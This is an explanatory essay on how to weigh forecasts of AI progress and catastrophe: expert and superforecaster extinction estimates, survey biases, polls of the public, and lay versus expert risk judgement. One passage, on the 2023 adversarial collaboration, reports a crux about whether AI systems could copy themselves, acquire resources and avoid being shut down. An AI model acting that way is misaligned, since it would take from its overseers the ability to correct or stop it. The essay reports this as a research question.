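People deciding whose forecast to trust can now also ask an AI system. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that on questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. In September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, which no AI had won before.

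Professional forecasters dispute how close AI is to replacing them. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published panel forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that scores both on the same questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the institute's summary left out important nuance from the full report, and argued that the best approach is for superforecasters to work with AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, because two forecasters who make different mistakes can do better together than either does alone.

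The Metaculus results weaken the case for giving AI experts extra weight on questions of this kind. Laypeople can now, in a few minutes, get a forecast about as good as a professional's. An expert who can't beat that forecast adds little to it, even if the expert is much better than an unaided layperson.

However, Metaculus's questions cover many subjects, and the ones used that summer had to have answers within months, so doing well on them is poor evidence about five-year forecasts of AI. A bot that leans on past trends would also face the panel's problem of deciding which trend to extend. The fairest test would give bots, AI researchers and superforecasters the same questions about AI, with deadlines ranging from three months to five years, and see whether the bots' accuracy falls faster than the researchers' as the deadlines get longer.

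## Expert estimates of catastrophe, which cannot yet be checked

By July 2025, anyone could check which forecasters in the tournament had come closest on the Mathematical Olympiad. The tournament's questions about human extinction run to 2100, so for now people can judge the forecasts only indirectly, by who made them, exactly what they were asked, and whether their answers change with the wording.

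### How far the estimates differ

The largest group to give estimates is the 2,778 AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023. In one version of the question, respondents gave a median probability of 5% to "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About two thirds thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

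In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Fifty-nine people, mostly leaders in AI safety, gave much higher figures in a February 2026 survey before a summit on threats to humanity's survival. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked about a smaller disaster in a 2026 survey on AI and national security, summarised in its *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

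| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
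| IST's respondents, 2026 | AI causes at least 10 million deaths | 2050 | 40% of them gave a chance of 5% or more |

Some of these gaps come from differences in the questions. Disempowerment includes people surviving but permanently losing control of their future, so the authors' 5% isn't the chance that everyone dies. The safety leaders' question didn't specify a cause, so a pandemic or a nuclear war would also count. Ten million deaths would be a terrible disaster, but would amount to about one person in 800.

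The wording can't explain the gap within the tournament, because experts and superforecasters there forecast the same event. The experts' figure was about eight times as high. The two groups also disagreed, though less sharply, about the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.1%.

Individual researchers' estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two estimates besides Hubinger's of more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If that condition has an even chance of holding, and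 there is no danger otherwise, Williams's figure implies an overall risk of 35%.

These details easily get lost. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's post correctly, including its ten-year deadline, but then describes it as a claim about 2030.

Asking an AI system does not settle the disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked language models the AI authors' question and gives the result in its title. But the models learned from text in which people argue about this question, so their answer probably reflects that debate more than it provides separate evidence.

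### Accuracy on short-run questions

The tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would help identify whose long-run forecasts to trust. If the most accurate forecasters had mostly given high estimates of the danger, or mostly low ones, that would have been a reason to adjust one's own estimate towards theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions with known outcomes and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

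Relying only on the most accurate quarter of the participants would give roughly the same estimate as relying on all of them. The two groups' records on these questions give no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' lower figure for AI or the experts' higher one.

The result rules out a strong link in this group but not a weak one. With 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.15. The true link could also be stronger than the measured one, because 38 questions, many about unlikely events that didn't happen, give only a rough measure of skill. If half of the variation in people's scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, which this sample could easily miss. Since the participants were all experts or superforecasters, the result is also weak evidence about how skilled forecasters differ from unskilled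 ones.

Ordinary accuracy scores also barely penalise mistakes about small probabilities. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening and a forecaster says 0.38%. On average, the mistake adds only 0.0007 to their Brier score, while giving a fair coin a 60% chance of landing heads adds 0.01. Someone could have an excellent record on everyday questions and still be wrong by a factor of eight about every rare disaster.

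Perhaps the questions about AI should count for more than the rest. The experts, who were more worried about extinction, had also done better on those. The superforecasters may have been less worried partly because they didn't expect AI to become powerful, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Even if they had given dangerously powerful AI only a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, becoming certain that it would arrive would double their extinction estimate from 0.38% to 0.76%, which is only a quarter of the experts' figure. The rest of the disagreement must be about what happens once such systems exist, which nobody has a track record of predicting.

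More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The 2030 answers will show whether people who are good at forecasting five to eight years ahead hold different views about extinction from those who are not. Even a clear link would be only indirect evidence about the risk of extinction, because good forecasters can share a mistake about an event unlike any they have seen.

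### Who answers

Surveys may also attract people who are already worried. About 85% of the researchers Grace's team contacted in 2023 did not take part. If worried researchers were much more likely to reply, the survey's median estimate would be too high.

Some of the survey's critics had declined to take it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and decided not to answer. He thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objected that some told respondents to assume machines would eventually be able to outperform people at every task. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she rarely answers such emails from strangers. She suggested that people who do answer may be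 more junior or keener to be heard, and noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Other critics pointed to the funding of AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey. It has received money from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that her team offered payment so that people without strong opinions would take part too. Extinction did not come up until the third page of questions. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest. Women responded about two thirds as often as the average researcher. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also responded less often, but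 they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would have reduced the median estimate.

Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or disempowerment. The headline figure therefore can't be due to people who were already committed to worrying about AI.

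A rough calculation supports Grace. An informal poll suggested that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents had stayed away because of their opinions, though she doubts it was so many. If a tenth did, they would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. Even if all of them would have answered close to zero, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which is still 5% by Grace's figures, assuming the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. Bias would have to be much stronger to bring the median below 5%. For example, if only 30% of AI authors really put the risk at 5% or more, they would have to have replied 2.3 times as often as their colleagues to make up half of the respondents.

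Selection is a much bigger problem in the smaller groups. The summit's attendees had chosen to work on threats to humanity's survival, and people who think such threats are negligible rarely make that choice. Their 25% estimate is evidence of what AI safety leaders believe, but it can't show that learning about AI safety leads people to that estimate. The tournament had a milder version of this problem, since about 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

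### What people mean by 5%

The reply about uninterested respondents helps Grace answer the concern about bias, but if people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, the 5% probably doesn't come from studying the problem. It may be what people say when they think something is unlikely but don't want to dismiss it.

Other features of the answers fit this explanation. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016 and again in 2023, although the forecast date for machines that could do every task had moved much earlier by then. If they had been working out the danger from the technology's progress, one would expect the danger to have moved as well. (It needn't have, if they also thought that safety research was progressing.)

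A narrower version of the question also received a higher answer. It asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so its probability can't be greater than that of all the ways together. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups' underlying opinions differed. Mentioning loss of control probably raised the estimates by bringing a vivid story to mind.

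Grace says that four versions of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%, and counts this as evidence that the result is robust. But all four versions asked for percentages, and estimates can change greatly when people answer in another form. When the tournament's researchers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. They showed another group examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds of "1 in" some number. That group's median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

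Neither figure is obviously the public's real opinion, and the experiment shows that people's unease about extinction doesn't correspond to a definite probability. On a percentage scale, someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may say 1% or 5% because smaller numbers feel strange. A list of rare accidents may lead people to give lower estimates by suggesting that extinction is similarly unlikely.

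AI experts work with numbers and may be more consistent than the public, but no one has tested whether their estimates of extinction risk change when they are asked for odds instead of percentages. Researchers could easily test this by asking half of the next survey's respondents for odds. If the median stayed near 1 in 20, the 5% figure would deserve considerably more trust.

Asking researchers what worries them is different from asking how likely they think extinction is. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey in which extinction was not among AI researchers' ten most common concerns. That is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because a person can think extinction has a one-in-20 chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

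### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why well-informed people disagree so much about its risks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the results. The concerned participants were all experts in the subject, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%.

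The exercise was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find what would settle their dispute. Over eight weeks, the two groups read and discussed each other's arguments. They then looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the long-run danger. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

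Neither group moved far towards the other. Resolving one of the strongest cruxes by 2030 was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The participants made fairly similar forecasts for the next few years, so events before 2030 would seldom favour one group's forecasts over the other's.

The institute found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other. They differed more about what would happen after 2030 and how to reason without close precedents. The sceptics started with a very low estimate because extinction is extremely rare, and they wanted strong evidence before raising it. They also expected change to be slow enough for people to respond. The concerned participants thought the arrival of systems more capable than people would be so unlike past events that history was a poor guide.

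The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including a large fall in population and very low well-being. So the sceptics were not confident that AI would turn out well. Much of the dispute was about how soon a bad outcome could happen and whether it would be as bad as extinction.

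The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so their views can't show how common either position is among experts. But the gap between the two sides remained after participants had weeks to consider the best arguments on each side, far longer than most survey respondents get, so more discussion won't necessarily produce agreement. If the gap comes mainly from how much weight people give to history, the AI experts would need more than knowledge of how neural networks work to win the argument.

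### The 2026 Delphi study

A larger group of experts has since estimated the chance of nearer and less extreme disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025, considering the following five years.

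The experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as before. The highest figure in the study's list of the most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons, followed by 16.6% for competition between developers or states. When the experts assumed that people would take practical steps to reduce the risks, they still gave all 24 kinds a chance above 5%, and five of them a chance above 10%.

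These numbers look far more alarming than the tournament's, but "catastrophe" had a much lower threshold. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or very serious damage to something like democracy. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes a million deaths about a hundred times as bad as a $100 billion loss. An expert who expected AI to cause a great deal of fraud could give a high figure without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

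The 24 figures are also hard to combine. If the 18 largest risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85%. But the risks overlap heavily. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for instance, could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons, and perhaps competition. If every catastrophe counted under several risks like this, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%. Finding out how likely a catastrophe is, rather than which risks to tackle first, requires a separate question about the total.

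The study is better suited to ranking risks, because a tendency to give high numbers raises every estimate but needn't change their order. Its estimates can also be checked, since they have a five-year deadline. By the end of 2030, people will know whether AI has killed a million people, and will probably be able to make a fair attempt at adding up the financial losses. Even then, the estimates will be tested against only a few related events, and whether AI caused a particular financial loss may be as contentious as the original forecast.

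### Using the numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, which they consider feelings expressed as numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they examine three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use the frequency of similar events, but no previous event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid because they have a well-tested theory of how it moves, but there is no comparable theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, which deserves trust only if the forecaster has a record on similar questions, and nobody has one.

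Shendruk similarly complains that Hubinger's 10% estimate sounds scientific and makes it seem as if he knows something other people don't. Dietterich doubts that survey respondents analyze the risks carefully before answering, and would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit.

Grace agrees that the forecasts aren't highly reliable but says nobody can avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. If it ignores the researchers' guesses, it will rely on somebody else's, probably without saying so. She adds that people used to claim nobody working in AI worried about extinction. The survey refutes this even if the 5% estimate is badly wrong.

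Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are too unreliable for fine comparisons of costs and benefits. But their argument applies equally to very low estimates and high ones. A minister who takes no precautions because experts can't justify an estimate of 5% is acting as though the risk were close to zero, which nobody has justified either.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the policy. Suppose that some safety measure would remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, that would save 2.4 million lives on average if the experts' 3% is right, and about 300,000 if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right. A cheap measure, such as making companies report dangerous failures, would be worth taking in either case. (The hundredth is itself a guess, so the measure also needs a plausible account of how it would help.)

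A long worldwide halt to AI development is different, because it could delay medical treatments and other benefits for billions of people. Someone who accepts the 25% estimate may think a halt clearly justified, while someone who accepts 0.38% may not. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That opinion depends on both how dangerous they think AI is and how much risk they consider acceptable.

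If the chance of AI causing extinction were 1 in 15 million, the same safety measure would save about five lives on average, and might not be worthwhile even if it were cheap. But a person would need very strong reasons to be that confident that AI won't cause extinction. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had weeks to produce such reasons, and they still put the chance at about 1 in 800.

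## What lay judgements of AI get right and wrong

Most laypeople have never trained an AI model or read a paper about one. They judge AI by a few conversations with a chatbot, the news, and what they would conclude about a person who behaved the same way. This often misleads them about what AI can do. It is less clear that they are wrong about how dangerous it is, partly because laypeople and risk analysts can mean different things by "dangerous".

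### Judging a model as if it were a person

Human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add up a bill, so a person who answers one hard question can probably answer many easier ones. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to go together too, even after seeing evidence that they don't. A chatbot's human-like manner probably encourages this expectation. Research summarised in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) found that people automatically expect a human-like interface to be more capable than a machine-like one.

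*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how people generalise from a language model's answers. The researchers collected 18,972 examples of such generalisation, using questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Most random pairs of questions led nobody to revise their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to.

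Some of the changes in people's expectations were mistaken. People who saw a correct answer to an economics question became more confident that the model would get a basic arithmetic sum right, but Llama-2, a model from Meta, got the economics right and the sum wrong. It also correctly tracked three footballers as they swapped positions, then failed at an almost identical puzzle.

Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the best match for users willing to rely on any answer that seemed more likely right than wrong, but the worst for users who needed to be 99% sure. The researchers concluded that larger models can create false confidence.

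The evidence for that conclusion is thin. At the 99% level, the scores ran only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. By a rough calculation, people would give a wrong answer from either model a little over a 60% chance of being right, with the figure for GPT-4 only about two percentage points higher. People were overconfident about every model's wrong answers, and GPT-4 gave fewer of them.

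People also assume that what is hard for them is hard for AI. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and did no worse on the problems that people found hard. But the 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to do worse on those. The drop they expected was about half as large as the one other participants expected for a person, so those predicting ChatGPT's results did not treat it entirely like a human student.

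This habit can make people trust AI too little as well as too much. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some misread the question in a way a person might, while others misread it bizarrely. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is an understandable mistake, but a review of baby food is a bizarre one. When the parents were offered a link to either the chatbot or some articles, 49% chose the chatbot after seeing understandable mistakes, compared with 39% after seeing bizarre ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, and a bizarre mistake was weak evidence about the others.

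In another of their experiments, 117 people repeatedly chose between a human and an AI for two types of task. The AI was better than the human at one type and worse at the other. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it all the tasks, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

Some people may be losing the habit of judging AI more harshly for mistakes on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), such mistakes did not put people off an AI tool significantly more than mistakes on hard tasks did. An exploratory analysis found the expected difference mainly among participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI.

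Professionals also mistakenly expect an AI that does one task well to do similar tasks well. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers against assuming that a model that can define a metaphor will also recognise one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The consultants could not tell where the AI would fail, despite knowing their own job well.

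Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, found that people became better at anticipating a model's mistakes after a short lesson on the kinds of question it tended to get wrong. The lesson did not make their own answers more accurate when they worked with the model, perhaps because people can know that an answer is unreliable without knowing the right one. There is also less to teach about better models. Five types of school mathematics problem, covering 38% of the errors, met the researchers' standard for a weakness worth teaching in GPT-3.5. Only one type, covering 11% of the errors, met it in the newer GPT-4o.

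The specific failures in these studies are out of date, since the best models of 2026 rarely get simple sums wrong, but their abilities are still uneven. METR's measurements of task length showed that models can handle far longer tasks in software than in clicking through websites, which most people would consider easier. Someone who has tested a model on hundreds of tasks will know about such gaps, which an hour of chatting with it probably won't reveal. The tester's judgement should therefore count for much more than a layperson's on what a model can do outside the tasks the layperson has tried.

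### Whether a therapist needs feelings

The analogy with people also influences what laypeople think AI would need to do a job. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published at leading venues and 825 US adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked which tasks an AI system could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things.

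| Task | Researchers who thought it requires experience | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 43% | 68% |
| Act as a fair judge | 33% | 61% |
| Write a complex book | 34% | 56% |
| Act as a teacher | 23% | 38% |
| Compose a top 40 song | 13% | 24% |

A person who thinks therapy requires feelings, and that AI has none, has a reason to dismiss AI therapists without looking at how their patients do. Someone impressed by an AI therapist may instead conclude that it must have feelings. AI researchers have good reason to resist both conclusions, because they have often seen a program match people at a task by a different method, as chess programs did by searching millions of moves. But some of the disagreement may be about what a therapist's job includes, rather than about AI. If part of the job is to care about the patient, a system that feels nothing can't do all of it, however good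 its advice.

The groups' estimates of whether AI has or will have subjective experience were much closer. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that some AI system already had it, and the median member of the public gave 5%. For 2100, the figures were 70% and 60%. Technical training seems to have made little difference to these answers, which is unsurprising because nobody has a well-tested theory of consciousness.

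### Similar worries but less hope

Researchers and the public largely agree about which harms to expect. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, University College London, 2026) compares answers from 4,260 AI researchers with surveys of the UK public. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

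The researchers and the public disagreed much more about the benefits. Only 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, but 36% of the public expected no positive impact. More of the public expected no positive impact than said the risks outweighed the benefits, so some of these answers were probably not well thought out. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public.

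The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different places and years. The researchers answered in the summer of 2024 and worked in 92 countries, with only 11% in the UK, while the public survey took place in Britain in 2023. The team found no substantial differences between the UK researchers and the rest, so nationality probably doesn't explain the gap. But only 7.6% of the researchers invited replied, and people enthusiastic about AI may be more likely both to work on it and to answer questions about it.

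When the team asked researchers what one thing worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. This understates their concern about losing control of AI, because the team counted "alignment and control" (4%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately. The three categories together come to at most about 8%, less than the 11% who named malicious use. Americans seem to have similar priorities. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

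The public is more pessimistic about AI than researchers are, more because it expects fewer benefits than because it imagines harms that researchers dismiss. Researchers may know about medical or scientific uses that the public hasn't heard of, and their judgement of those uses should count for more. But whether the benefits outweigh the risks also depends on who receives the benefits. An illustrator who expects to lose commissions can accept everything a researcher says about drug discovery and still expect to be worse off.

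### How the wording of a poll changes the answer

In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had repeatedly broken into other organisations' systems, several pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares four of these polls, from Quinnipiac University, The Economist, AP-NORC and CBS News, with one that Fox News ran in January.

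| Poll | Question, in short | Share choosing "too fast", or "slow down" or "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% |
| The Economist, 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough, or at about the right pace? | 64% |
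| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace? | 59% |
| CBS News, 16–18 September | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up? | 55% |

Quinnipiac and CBS News polls offered similar choices within days of each other, but 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to stop development, compared with 12% of CBS's. Quinnipiac's wording made stopping sound temporary, gave a reason for it, and implied that nobody had evaluated the systems' safety yet. The wording may not account for the whole gap, because Quinnipiac calls random phone numbers, while YouGov, which ran the CBS poll, uses a panel that people sign up to join.

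Offering a middle option also affects survey results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys that used random samples. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% chose that answer, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, a ratio of more than five to one. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, without a middle option, 55% said harm and 34% said good, a ratio of less than two to one. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction.

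Polls about extreme danger need similar care. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. He is probably right, but the poll is very weak evidence of how large they think the risk is. Someone who puts it at one in a thousand may well be concerned. The public's numerical estimates also change enormously with the answer format.

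Politics affects these answers too. In the AP-NORC poll, which Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Democrats are unlikely to know that much more, or less, about AI than Republicans. President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown that month, and some people were probably following politicians they trusted. An official can reasonably conclude from these polls that most Americans want more caution, but can't use them to estimate how dangerous AI is.

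### What one evening's argument can do

Lay opinions about AI danger may also change quickly when people hear the case for it. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After a 13-minute talk, he had a longer conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event.

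The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The jump makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose from about 51% to 57%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

Most of the people who changed their estimates were newcomers. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

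Before the evening event, newcomers gave roughly the same estimates as people who already knew the subject, but afterwards the newcomers' estimates tended to be higher. It is reasonable for newcomers to change their minds more, because the arguments are new to them. But if they had only learned what the others already knew, the two groups' estimates should have stayed close together. Perhaps a good argument is most persuasive before people have had time to think of replies.

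The sample and the changes were both small, though. The attendees had chosen to hear a talk about AI killing everyone and were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their high estimates don't represent the public's. Some may have felt they should agree with the speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. A second survey a few months later would show whether the changes lasted.

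### Dread, control and fairness

Experts and laypeople disagreed about danger long before AI. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein reported how several groups rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies. A group of students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while fifteen specialists in risk assessment ranked it 20th. The specialists considered X-rays more dangerous than nuclear power, but the League's members considered them much less dangerous.

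The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, while the laypeople's ratings did so only loosely. Ignorance of the death rates was not the main reason. When asked to estimate deaths in an ordinary year, the laypeople gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all 30 activities, yet still rated it the riskiest. In later work, Slovic found that laypeople rate a hazard as riskier when it inspires dread, when people can't control their exposure, when it could kill many at once, and when the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit.

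Slovic concluded that laypeople have a broader idea of risk than experts do, and that some of the considerations they add deserve respect. A thousand deaths among mountaineers who chose to climb are arguably not equivalent to a thousand deaths among people living beside someone else's factory. AI has most of the features that worried the laypeople Slovic studied, since few people feel that they control its development or expect an equal share of the profits. Experts care about fairness too, and a large majority of the researchers in the University College London survey worried that AI's harms and benefits would be distributed unequally.

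Critics reply that this interpretation gives people too much credit for a mistake. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Laws of Fear* (2002) that ordinary people are often wrong about the facts, and that their quick, emotional reactions are not a rival form of rationality. People who are frightened of something may call it uncontrollable and unfair because they are frightened, rather than the other way round. If a government spends its money on the risks people dread most instead of the ones that kill the most people, more people will die.

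Slovic's own results give both sides some support. Laypeople gave a low estimate of deaths from nuclear power in an ordinary year, so they were not just confused about the death toll. But many of them also thought that a bad year could bring tens of thousands of deaths, and knowledge of reactors is relevant to judging that prediction.

The experts may also have differed less from the public than the study suggests. It included only fifteen experts, and when Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies of this kind in 2001, they found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than the public.

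One way to tell whether a judgement rests on a factual mistake or on a value is to give people the missing facts and see whether they change their minds. If someone stops worrying about AI's water consumption after seeing the figures, the worry rested on a mistake. Someone else may learn that an automated system for deciding benefit claims makes fewer errors than the staff, but still object because nobody will have to explain a refusal. That objection rests on a value, so better statistics won't settle it.

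### What the sheep farmers knew

Laypeople sometimes know facts that experts don't. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied what happened to hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, when rain washed radioactive caesium onto their pastures. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Its scientists expected the problem to last three weeks, but the last restrictions did not end until 2012.

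The scientists had based their prediction on clay soils, which bind caesium. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, caesium stays available to plants, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. The scientists also misunderstood hill farming. To test whether a mineral spread on the ground would absorb the caesium, they fenced sheep into small plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would lose condition in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists ignored them, and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

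Wynne's case is often cited in defence of lay knowledge, but it supports only the narrower claim that people without formal credentials can gain expertise through experience. The farmers knew about sheep from decades of practice with good feedback. They did not discover the mistake about soil, which was a matter for soil scientists. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who also study expertise, therefore describe people like the farmers as experts without certificates. A city-dweller with a strong opinion about radiation but no such experience could not have helped the scientists.

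Many harms from AI depend on how people use a system as well as on the system itself. A teacher may know that pupils copy a tutoring program's hints without reading them, which no test of the program alone would reveal.

### How much evidence is enough

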